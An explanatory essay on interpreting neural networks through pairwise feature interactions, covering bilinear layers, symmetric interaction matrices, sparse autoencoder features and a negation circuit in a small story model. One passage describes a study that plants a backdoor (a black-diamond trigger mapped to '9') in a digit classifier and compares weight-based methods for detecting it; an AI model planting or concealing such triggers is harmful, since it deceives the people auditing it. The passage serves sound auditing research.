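# Explaining a model's output through interactions between pairs of features

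## Why some outputs cannot be explained one feature at a time

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. One common method, attribution, divides a single prediction among the features of the input, giving each feature one score. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a certain word or the fact that a passage is in French. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses the example of a network that rates the sentiment of a paragraph, where attribution scores the influence of each word. Pairwise explanation adds a score for every pair of features. In most layers of a network, these pair scores can only approximate the layer's computation. Some layers, however, multiply two linear functions of their input, and there the pair scores follow from the weights (the numbers set by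 training) and sum exactly to the output.

Some outputs can be explained only by looking at how pairs of features interact. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) ran two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad." DistilBERT, a small language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. Their method, which scores pairs of words, found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, even though "bad" is negative by itself. In the convolutional network, it found mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

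Negation is awkward for attribution because "not" can apply to any concept, so by itself it doesn't narrow down the answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a prompt asking for an animal that is not an amphibian with one asking which country the Colosseum is in. In the Colosseum prompt, "Colosseum" and "country" each push the model towards "Italy", and an explanation can add up the two effects.

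### Two tables that no list of single scores can reproduce

The difficulty arises even with two features that are either present (1) or absent (0). In the table below, *a* is 1 when a phrase contains a negation word, and *b* is 1 when it contains a negative word. The output is the logical AND of *a* and *b*, so it is 1 only when the phrase negates a criticism.

| *a*: negation word | *b*: negative word | Example | *a* AND *b* |
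|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "a film" | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | "bad" | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | "not a film" | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | "not bad" | 1 |

Now let *b* be 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and let the output be 1 when the phrase is favourable. The output is then the exclusive or (XOR) of the two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on.

| *a*: negation word | *b*: "good", not "bad" | Example | *a* XOR *b* |
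|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "bad" | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | "good" | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | "not bad" | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | "not good" | 0 |

Suppose the output were a constant plus one score for *a* and one score for *b*, each added when its feature is on. Then the outputs with both features off and both features on would have to sum to the same total as the two outputs with only one feature on, since both sums contain the constant twice and each score once. For AND the totals are 1 and 0, and for XOR they are 0 and 2, so no choice of constant and scores can produce either function. Adding a multiple of the product *ab* makes both possible. The multiple is the first total minus the second, so AND equals *ab* and XOR equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

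Attribution methods still return scores for such functions, but the scores are misleading. Integrated Gradients, a standard method, adds up each feature's effect along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. Janizek and colleagues applied it to a network that computes XOR, with both features off as the baseline. It gave the same scores when both features were on as when both were off, although two effects cancel in the first case and there are no effects in the second. A similar problem occurs with AND, written as the product *ab*. When both features are on, Integrated Gradients gives each half the credit, just as it does for the average of *a* and *b*, even though the two functions give different outputs when only one feature is on. Importance scores computed over a whole dataset have a related defect. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*,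 König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) argue that the commonly used ones mix cooperative effects into the features' individual contributions.

A single score can account for "not bad" if the list of features includes one for the whole phrase. Language models may in fact represent negation this way. Zhou and colleagues studied two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that they mostly build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes words like "solid". To a lesser extent, the models also suppress the negated concept. But some part of the model still has to combine "not" with "gas" to produce the new feature, and explaining that step raises the same problem as the AND table.

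### Activations, directions and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers, the activations, at each token's position. Attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) take turns adding to that vector. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, while MLPs work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each element of the result, and usually multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

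Activations don't come with labels showing which features they represent. A common working hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers, and that the activation vector's extent along that direction gives the feature's strength on the current input. A logit also measures the vector's extent along a direction, after a rescaling step. Networks seem to represent more features than their vectors have entries, by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition, and because of it they can't identify features by examining the vector's entries one at a time.

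Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many of the features have a plain interpretation, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) points out that this kind of dictionary doesn't show how the features form.

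### Why an ordinary layer has no finite list of pairs

Much of this happens in the MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. MLPs are hard to explain one feature at a time because they use a nonlinear activation function. The simplest example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function acts on each element separately, but each element is already a weighted sum of all the input features, so the nonlinearity makes every feature's effect depend on all the others.

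The number of interaction terms can grow quickly even for a single unit. Suppose three features are each 0 or 1, and a unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* − 1). Its output equals *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − *abc*, which includes all three pairs and a three-way term with a weight of the same size. With ten features, the same kind of unit needs 1,013 terms, of which only 45 are pairs. The rest range from triples to the product of all ten, and every term has weight 1 or −1, so no order of interaction is negligible. If the features vary continuously, as they do in real models, no finite sum of products can match the unit's output exactly, because any such sum is smooth and ReLU has a corner.

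The second derivative of the output with respect to two features measures how much one feature's effect changes as the other increases. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and within each piece every second derivative is zero. Janizek and colleagues note that methods relying on second derivatives at the input therefore detect no interactions in such a network, even where it has learned some. Their own method replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation and accumulates the second derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input. It recovers the negative interaction in XOR. However, the resulting pair score applies only to one input and one baseline, so a different sentence needs a new calculation.

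*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) describes a ReLU layer as a linear layer followed by a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some elements and deletes the others. To explain the output, we would need to say which input features set the mask. But the only general way to find the mask is to run the complete input through the layer and see which elements are positive, which already requires the computation we were trying to explain.

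### Layers that multiply

Gated layers compute the mask separately. They apply two weight matrices, *W* and *V*, to the same input *x*, pass one result through an activation function σ, and multiply the two element by element (written ⊙) to get (*Wx*) ⊙ σ(*Vx*). Dauphin, Fan and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016). Its σ ranges from 0 to 1, so σ(*Vx*) controls how much of *Wx* gets through. A later variant, SwiGLU, is now standard in open models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those that use it.

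Removing the activation function leaves a bilinear layer, (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*). Each side is linear in the input, but their product is quadratic, so doubling the input quadruples the output. This is enough to compute both tables for features that are 0 or 1. If one side of a unit equals *a* and the other equals *b*, the unit outputs *ab*, which is AND. If both sides equal *a* − *b*, it outputs (*a* − *b*)², or *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*, which is XOR. More generally, multiplying two weighted sums of features can only produce products of two features, including a feature times itself. Ten features give 55 possible terms, however many units the layer has, because adding up units changes only the coefficients. The coefficients for a given output, arranged in a square grid, form its interaction matrix.

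Multiplicative models are much older than this use of them. In *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000) represented face images with one vector for the person and another for the pose. They multiplied the two because adding separate contributions could not capture how one factor changes the effect of the other. In image recognition, *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) multiplied the outputs of two networks at each location in an image to obtain their pairwise interactions. Later work on bilinear layers usually credits Mnih and Hinton's *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* (2007), although the product in their model combines the vectors of the preceding words with the vector of the word to be predicted, while both factors in a bilinear layer are computed from the same input.

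Bilinear layers work better than their simplicity might suggest. Dauphin and colleagues tested them mainly to measure how much the gate's activation function contributed. On a benchmark of about a billion words, a purely linear network reached a perplexity of 115 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Bilinear layers reduced it to 61, and the full gated layers reduced it by about another 20 points. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) then compared several types of layer in transformers, keeping size and amount of computation equal. After full training, log-perplexity was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer, whose aim was to build better models, credited the improvement to "divine benevolence" and had no explanation for it.

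Sharkey saw a different use for the result, because the layer performed respectably and could be analysed with linear algebra. One motive was to fill a gap in existing theory. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had published a mathematical framework for analysing transformers, but it worked only for models made of attention layers because nobody could write the MLPs in linear terms. With bilinear layers, the framework extends to both. The other motive was a concern about superposition. If the number of features a network can represent grows exponentially with its size, nobody will ever finish listing them, and any assurance of safety that depends on a complete list is impossible. Sharkey hoped to understand the process that builds features from a smaller set of parts, much as a programmer can understand a program without examining every input it might receive.

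The note contains no experiments, and Sharkey labels the part about building features as speculative. The note also assumes that people can make sense of very large linear maps, because interpretability would otherwise be hopeless. Pearce and colleagues later trained models with bilinear layers and examined how their features interact. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found an output feature that fires on words like "not" and raises the logits of positive words. Its largest interactions look like an AND gate, in which features for negative sentiment combine strongly with features for negation but neither kind does much alone. They say they picked this example by hand.

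To conclude from such a result that the model flips sentiment because of this pair of features, we need to answer three questions, each with a different sort of evidence. The first is what the interaction matrix is and how it follows from the weights, which algebra can answer. The second is how to read the matrix, which is harder because a matrix over thousands of features has millions of entries and its appearance depends on which features we list. The third is whether an entry describes a cause of the model's behaviour, which requires experiments. The negation experiments of Zhou and colleagues give a reason to keep this question separate from the other two. Inserting a negation moved the logits of Llama-3.1-8B towards the correct answer in 97.4% of their test cases, but the model preferred that answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts. When they cut late attention layers off from most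 of the prompt, the second figure rose to 67.8%. The model had combined "not" with the concept after it, but later layers were overriding the result.

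## From a layer's weights to an interaction matrix

The interaction matrix of a bilinear layer comes from multiplying out brackets. A hidden unit is one element of the product (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*). It has two weight vectors, a row *w* of *W* and the matching row *v* of *V*, and its output is (*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*), where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. With two inputs, the brackets multiply out to

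*w*₁*v*₁*x*₁² + *w*₁*v*₂*x*₁*x*₂ + *w*₂*v*₁*x*₂*x*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂*x*₂².

With *n* inputs there are *n*² terms of this kind, and the coefficient of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is *w*ᵢ*v*ⱼ. These coefficients form a matrix, the outer product *wv*ᵀ, with *w*ᵢ*v*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. The unit's output is then *x*ᵀ(*wv*ᵀ)*x*, where *x*ᵀ*Mx* means the sum of all the entries of *M*, each multiplied by the input for its row and the input for its column.

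A layer has many hidden units, and usually a further matrix *P* that turns their outputs into the layer's output vector. Suppose we want to explain the value along one output direction *u*, such as the direction for a class logit. That value is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, in which the weight *c*ₐ of unit *a* is the dot product of *u* with that unit's column of *P*. Each unit's output has the form *x*ᵀ*Mx*, so the sum has it too, and its matrix is the same weighted sum of the units' matrices:

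*M* = Σₐ *c*ₐ*w*ₐ*v*ₐᵀ,

where *w*ₐ and *v*ₐ are now the two weight vectors of unit *a*. Nothing in this derivation depends on data, and it involves no approximation. Sharkey calls a layer that reduces to a sum of pairs in this way "additively pairwise nonlinear".

### Stacking the matrices into a tensor

Each output direction has its own matrix. To keep them all in one object, we can stack the hidden units' matrices into a three-way array, the bilinear tensor, with one axis for hidden units and two for inputs. Its entry *w*ₐᵢ*v*ₐⱼ is the coefficient of the input pair *i* and *j* in hidden unit *a*. Multiplying the tensor by *P* along the hidden-unit axis replaces that axis with one for outputs. The matrix for direction *u* is then the sum of the slices along the output axis, weighted by the entries of *u*.

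The tensor is much larger than the weights that produce it. In the six-layer model that Pearce and colleagues trained on children's stories, each bilinear layer has 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs, for a total of about 3.1 million weights. The tensor over hidden units has 537 million entries, and the one over outputs has 134 million. A single interaction matrix is a more manageable 512 by 512. There is no need to write out either tensor, because each is a sum with one simple term per hidden unit, and most calculations can use those terms directly. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses this kind of shortcut to compute a training loss without forming the full set of pairwise products.

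Because the number of weights is small, the interaction matrices of different outputs are also not independent. They all combine the same 2,048 units in different proportions, so changing one unit's weights usually changes many of the matrices.

Gated layers have no such tensor. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that we can still stack a gated layer's three weight matrices into a three-way array, but only as a way of storing them. Contracting the array with two copies of the input doesn't give the layer's output, because the layer applies an activation function partway through the computation.

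### Why only the symmetric part counts

The matrix *M* contains more than the output needs. The products *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂*x*₁ are the same number, so only the sum of their two coefficients affects the output. A layer with coefficients 1 and 0 computes the same thing as one with 0 and 1, or with 7 and −6. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, give a short argument for the general case. The output *x*ᵀ*Mx* is a single number, and a number equals its own transpose, so *x*ᵀ*Mx* = *x*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*x* for every input. We can therefore replace *M* with the average of itself and its transpose,

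*Q* = ½(*M* + *M*ᵀ),

without changing any output. This *Q* is the interaction matrix. It is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row *i* and column *j* equals the one in row *j* and column *i*. The part we have thrown away, ½(*M* − *M*ᵀ), contributes exactly zero on every input.

Symmetrising splits a pair's coefficient evenly between two off-diagonal entries, *Q*ᵢⱼ and *Q*ⱼᵢ. Both appear in the sum, so the pair's interaction contribution is 2*Q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. A diagonal entry appears once and contributes *Q*ᵢᵢ*x*ᵢ².

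The simplest case is the AND unit, which outputs *x*₁*x*₂. Its weight vectors are *w* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). A different layer can compute the same function with two squaring units, which output (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² and have output weights ¼ and −¼. The *x*₁² and *x*₂² terms cancel, and the cross terms add up to *x*₁*x*₂. For example, on the input (3, 2), the first layer gives 3 × 2 = 6 and the other gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The table lists the four matrix entries at each step.

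| | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, *x*₁ · *x*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same unit with *w* and *v* swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either of these, symmetrised | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| −¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² | −¼ | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| Sum of the two squares | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The two layers have different weights and even a different number of units, but the same interaction matrix. Someone who studied the second layer unit by unit would find one that responds to the sum of the inputs and one that responds to their difference, and might not notice that together they do nothing except multiply. (The sum and the difference are also the eigenvectors of this matrix.)

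### One function, one symmetric matrix

The match in the table is guaranteed because a quadratic function has only one symmetric matrix. To see why, suppose we can run a layer but not look at its weights. If we set input *i* to 1 and the rest to 0, the output is *Q*ᵢᵢ. If we set inputs *i* and *j* to 1 together, the output is *Q*ᵢᵢ + *Q*ⱼⱼ + 2*Q*ᵢⱼ. Subtracting the outputs for *i* and *j* alone and halving the result gives *Q*ᵢⱼ. The outputs thus determine every entry, so two layers compute the same quadratic function exactly when their symmetric matrices are equal. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses the general version of this fact, known as polarisation, which covers polynomials of any degree.

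The weights themselves are not unique in this way. Breslow (2026) notes in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that swapping *w* and *v* leaves a product unit's output unchanged, as does multiplying one by a number and dividing the other by it. With an activation function on one side, both changes generally alter the output. Swapping would preserve it only if σ(*z*)/*z* were the same for every *z*, which requires σ to be linear. The gate is therefore a distinct map in a gated layer, whereas the two maps in a bilinear layer are interchangeable.

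Comparing raw weights can therefore mislead, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared symmetrised tensors instead. Their similarity score, calculated from the weights alone, measures how closely two models' outputs would agree on average over random Gaussian inputs. To test it, they trained a one-layer bilinear network to read house numbers, then planted a backdoor by continuing the training with 10% of the images marked with a small black diamond and labelled "9". The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply each method separated versions of the network saved before the backdoor from those saved after it. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, comparing raw weights gave 0.15, and comparing tensors gave 0.24, or 0.43 using only the slice for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the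 diamond gave 0.62, but an auditor would have to know the trigger already. All these versions came from one continuous training run, in which hidden units are unlikely to swap positions, so the test if anything favoured raw weights. Two networks trained separately could compute the same function with weight matrices that have nothing recognisable in common.

Uniqueness requires the two functions to agree on all inputs. When real inputs occupy only part of the space, different matrices can give the same outputs on every input the model encounters. Many transformers, for example, rescale each vector to a fixed length before it enters the MLP. On vectors of fixed length, adding the same number to every diagonal entry of *Q* only shifts the output by a constant. The model's behaviour on its actual inputs would therefore not be enough to recover the matrix, although the weights still determine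 it.

### What a single hidden unit can contribute

One hidden unit by itself can only produce a very restricted interaction matrix. For weight vectors *w* and *v*, the matrix is ½(*wv*ᵀ + *vw*ᵀ). Multiplying it by any vector *z* gives

½(*v*·*z*)*w* + ½(*w*·*z*)*v*,

which is always some combination of *w* and *v*. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its possible results, so here the rank is at most two, whether the layer has two inputs or ten thousand.

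The same formula gives the eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Write |*w*| for the length of *w*, and try *z* = |*v*|*w* + |*w*|*v*. The result is *z* again, times (*w*·*v* + |*w*||*v*|)/2. Trying |*v*|*w* − |*w*|*v* gives the other eigenvalue, so the pair is

(*w*·*v* ± |*w*||*v*|)/2,

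and the rest are zero. *SmoothHess* (2023), which studies feature interactions in ReLU networks, proves this as a lemma without the factor of one half. The dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so one eigenvalue is never negative and the other is never positive. If *w* and *v* are nonzero and not parallel, there is exactly one of each sign, as *On yielding and jointly yielding entries of Euclidean distance matrices* (2016) proves in a purely mathematical setting. The unit *x*₁*x*₂ has eigenvalues ½ and −½. The unit (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², whose two weight vectors coincide, has eigenvalues 2 and 0.

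In plainer terms, every hidden unit is a difference of two squares. We can always rescale *w* and *v* to equal length without changing their product, and then

(*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*) = ¼((*w* + *v*)·*x*)² − ¼((*w* − *v*)·*x*)².

This is the identity behind the table, with general weight vectors *w* and *v* in place of the two inputs. One pattern in the input raises the unit's output and another lowers it. If *w* and *v* are parallel, only one of the two squares remains.

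Each unit supplies at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so an interaction matrix with many nonzero eigenvalues needs many units. For example, a matrix with five positive and three negative eigenvalues needs at least five units. Five are enough, because any positive term can be combined with a negative term into a single product. The layer of two squares in the table therefore has one more unit than necessary.

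### Biases and the limits of a purely quadratic layer

So far every term has been a product of two inputs. Many layers also have biases, constants that they add to each linear map, and a hidden unit then computes (*w*·*x* + *b*)(*v*·*x* + *c*). Multiplying out gives

(*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*) + (*c* *w*·*x* + *b* *v*·*x*) + *bc*.

Pearce and colleagues call the three parts the interaction, linear and constant terms. In an ordinary layer, a bias is a constant added before the activation function. Here each bias also multiplies the output of the other map, so the biases create effects that depend on single features.

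We can handle these terms by appending a constant 1 to the input and each bias to its weight vector. This makes the unit a product of two dot products again, so everything above applies to a matrix with one extra row and column. The extra row and column each hold half of every linear coefficient, and the corner where they meet holds the constant term. A linear effect then counts as an interaction between a feature and the constant 1.

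XOR is a convenient example. Its formula, *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, has the following matrix.

| | *a* | *b* | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | −1 | ½ |
| *b* | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

A layer can compute XOR with the unit (*a* − ½)(*b* − ½), an output weight of −2, and a second unit that supplies the missing constant of ½. Without biases, a layer can use (*a* − *b*)², which has no linear terms and whose interaction matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it. The two versions agree on all four rows of the XOR table because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, but at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 the first gives 2 and the second gives 4. So when features are always either 0 or 1, the same effect can appear as a self-interaction or as a linear term, depending on how the model learned it.

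If a layer has no biases, its output is purely quadratic, so it can't compute some simple functions. The output is zero when the input is zero, so the layer can't have a threshold or a default value. Doubling the input quadruples the output, so no effect can be proportional to a feature. Reversing the sign of the whole input leaves the output unchanged, because both factors in every product change sign. For example, a layer whose only input is a number that is positive for praise and negative for criticism can measure how strong an opinion is, but not whether it is favorable. Adding a second input for negation helps, because the product of sentiment and negation changes sign when only the sentiment does. An input that is always on at about the same strength can also stand in for the missing biases.

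Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that performance didn't suffer. The exception was a puzzle in which a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit closely resembled a hidden target image or its negative. This decision depends on a threshold, which the biases supplied as a negative constant. A model without biases instead relied on quadratic regularities in its training data that did not generalise well. Pearce and colleagues report that models with biases often learn such regularities too.

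Within a transformer, the lack of linear terms matters less, because the skip connection, which adds each layer's output to its input, passes the input on with its sign intact. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, prove that the layer itself could not replace this connection. No gated layer without biases can equal another such layer plus a nonzero linear map, provided that the activation function is smooth at zero and equals zero there. Their focus is SwiGLU and its relatives, but a bilinear layer also meets these conditions. The proof considers very small inputs. Dividing the input by 1,000 divides a linear map's output by 1,000 but a bilinear layer's output by a million, so near zero the bilinear layer's output is too small to match the linear map's, however many hidden units the layer has. A ReLU layer, however, can reproduce the skip connection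 with a limited number of extra units, because ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) equals *z*.

If we include the skip connection, the value along an output direction *u* is *u*·*x* + *x*ᵀ*Qx*. The matrix with the extra row and column can also represent the *u*·*x* term if we add *u*/2 to both its last column and its last row.

### Convolutions

The derivation also works for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to a square patch at every position of an image. The layer's input has several channels (red, green and blue, for example, or the outputs of an earlier layer). Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, multiply two convolutions element by element and adapt the derivation by flattening each patch into a single vector. With *n* channels and patches *K* pixels wide, the vector has *nK*² entries, so each output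 channel has an interaction matrix of *nK*² by *nK*². For 16 channels and patches 3 pixels wide, the matrix is 144 by 144.

Each entry of this matrix refers to two channels and two places within the patch, such as the top left corner of one channel and the centre of another. The same matrix applies at every position in the image, but pixels too far apart to share a patch don't interact in that layer.

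These layers have no output matrix *P*, so each output channel is a single hidden unit. Algebraically, a single unit can have at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whether or not it has been trained. In a maze-solving agent built from these layers, Oozeer and colleagues found just two nonzero eigenvalues for individual channels and many more for a direction that combined several channels. They take this as a sign that the individual channels are not an informative basis, but the count for individual channels would have been the same if every channel had a clear meaning.

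## Choosing the features whose pairs are listed

In a language model, the rows and columns of an interaction matrix stand for entries of the activation vector. Knowing that entry 17 interacts strongly with entry 340 doesn't explain the output, because neither entry has a known meaning. Nothing in the architecture requires them to have one either. If we rotated the activation space and adjusted every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would compute the same outputs using entirely different entries. To get pairs that a person can understand, we have to rewrite the matrix in terms of features.

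### The change of basis

Suppose a dictionary expresses the layer's input as a weighted sum of directions, *x* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *z*ᵢ is its activation. Write *B*(*x*, *y*) for the output vector that the symmetrised bilinear tensor gives for two vectors *x* and *y*. The layer uses the same input twice, so its output is *B*(*x*, *x*). Since *B* is linear in each of its two arguments, we can multiply out the brackets as before:

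*B*(*x*, *x*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*B*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ).

Each *B*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) is still a vector. If the direction *e*ₐ reads off the output feature *a* that we want to explain, the interaction weight of the pair is

*e*ₐ · *B*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ).

This equals *f*ᵢᵀ*Qf*ⱼ, where *Q* is the interaction matrix for the output direction *e*ₐ. The new matrix has one row and one column per feature and describes the same function.

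However, the pattern of weights can look quite different. For example, the unit that outputs *x*₁*x*₂ has a matrix with zeros on the diagonal. If the features are *f*₁ = (1, 0) and *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the input is (*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂, 0.8*z*₂) and the output is 0.8*z*₁*z*₂ + 0.48*z*₂². The unit is a pure AND gate in the original coordinates, but the second feature can now raise the output even when *z*₁ is zero.

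Each sparse autoencoder feature has two directions, so we also have to decide which one represents it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of an encoder direction, which determines from the activations whether the feature fires, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two can give different impressions of the same feature. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder directions line up with a coherent group of input tokens, while hardly any decoder directions line up with a coherent group of output tokens. In the late layers, the pattern is reversed.

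Interaction weights should use the decoder directions of the input features, because those add up to *x*, and the encoder direction of the output feature, because we want to know what makes it fire. Pearce and colleagues use this combination. Their formula then applies a ReLU to the total, but the autoencoders they trained keep only the 30 largest activations on each token. Whether an output feature fires therefore depends partly on how strong the other output features are, which its own interaction matrix doesn't include.

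### Weights and contributions

A pair's interaction weight depends on the model and the dictionary, and is the same for every input. Its interaction contribution is 2*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ times that weight, so it changes with the input and is zero unless both features are active. When activations are sparse, most pairs therefore contribute nothing, whatever their weights. The dictionaries that Pearce and colleagues used for their model of children's stories have 2,048 features, four for each of the 512 activation entries. That gives about 2.1 million pairs for every output feature, counting each feature's pair with itself. If 30 features are active on a token, at most 465 of those pairs can contribute.

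A large weight may therefore connect two features that never fire together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe this problem for the simpler case of a linear connection from one feature to another. Because feature directions overlap, two unrelated features can have a large weight between them. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features never fired together. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

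Interaction matrices should have the same problem. A symmetric matrix over 512 entries contains 131,328 independent numbers. Rewritten over 2,048 features, it has 2.1 million weights, or 16 for each independent number, so training can't set all the weights separately. If one pair gets a large weight, pairs of features with similar directions will get part of it too, whether or not the model uses those pairs.

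One remedy is to rank pairs by their average contribution over a sample of text. This removes pairs that never fire, but it makes the ranking depend on the sample. In the backdoored digit classifier described earlier, clean images would never activate the features of the black diamond, so a ranking computed on them would leave out the interactions an auditor most needs to find. The weights would still contain those interactions, mixed in with the interference.

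### The sentiment negation circuit

The negation example of Pearce and colleagues shows what a matrix looks like after this change of basis. It comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, which they trained on a cleaned version of TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the model's MLPs.

Pearce and colleagues found two output features in layer 4 that fire on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the logits of words like "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises those of words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.975, where −1 would mean exactly opposite, so the two features are roughly opposite ends of a single axis. Pearce and colleagues examine the interactions of the first, which they call the not-good feature, apparently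 after the phrase it helps to produce.

The MLP can combine only information that is already present at the word "not". The largest interactions for the not-good feature involve two groups of input features. One group marks the current token as a negation. The other raises the logits of negative words, presumably because earlier layers have detected something unpleasant in the story so far. Pairs with one feature from each group have strong positive weights, while the weight of each feature with itself is negligible. The matrix also includes one feature that favors positive words, and its interactions have the opposite sign.

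These weights act like an AND gate, except that the effect is graded, so doubling either activation doubles the pair's contribution. The weights in the circuit also stand out from the rest of the matrix, where weights between different features have a standard deviation of only 0.004.

The example is a cherry-picked circuit, so it can't show how often a matrix will be this easy to read. As numerical support, Pearce and colleagues approximated the not-good feature's activation using only the two eigenvectors with outlying eigenvalues. The approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. This supports the idea that two directions account for much of the activation. But the calculation uses the layer's actual input and skips the input dictionary, so it doesn't test whether the listed pairs account for the output. Pearce and colleagues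 also report no experiment in which they removed the negation features to see whether the prediction changed, so the circuit remains a hypothesis about what causes the prediction.

The paper also describes one group of input features inconsistently, as favoring negative words when it explains the matrix and positive words when it explains the geometry. Only the first description fits a circuit that flips negative sentiment to positive.

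### What a learned dictionary costs

In Pearce and colleagues' method, *Q* depends only on the model's weights, but the dictionary comes from data, in this case about 150 million tokens. They present the method as a way to understand a model from its weights alone, though they list this dependence on data among its limitations. A different dictionary would give different pairs for the same model.

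How long the dictionary is trained can also change the conclusions. In a larger bilinear model with 335 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of the same MLP, each for twice as long as the one before. Normalized reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation between a feature's activation and its approximation by two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. A researcher who stopped after the shortest run would have concluded that most output features depend on their inputs in a complicated way, although the longest run suggests that many are fairly simple. The correlation was still rising over the last doubling, from 0.52 to 0.59, so the final figure may not be right either.

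Reconstruction error is a separate problem, because a layer that multiplies its inputs also multiplies the errors. Let *r* be the part of the input that the dictionary reproduces and *ε* the part it misses, so that *x* = *r* + *ε*. The output is then

*r*ᵀ*Qr* + 2*r*ᵀ*Qε* + *ε*ᵀ*Qε*.

Only the first term appears in the list of pairs. The second contains the error's interactions with every active feature, and the third is the error's interaction with itself. For example, suppose a layer squares the input's extent along some direction and the dictionary recovers 90% of that extent. The listed pairs then account for 81% of the output. Almost all of the missing 19% comes from the second term, so a small error can matter even when its square is tiny. The pair scores still sum exactly to the output if we include the error as one more feature, but nobody knows what that feature means.

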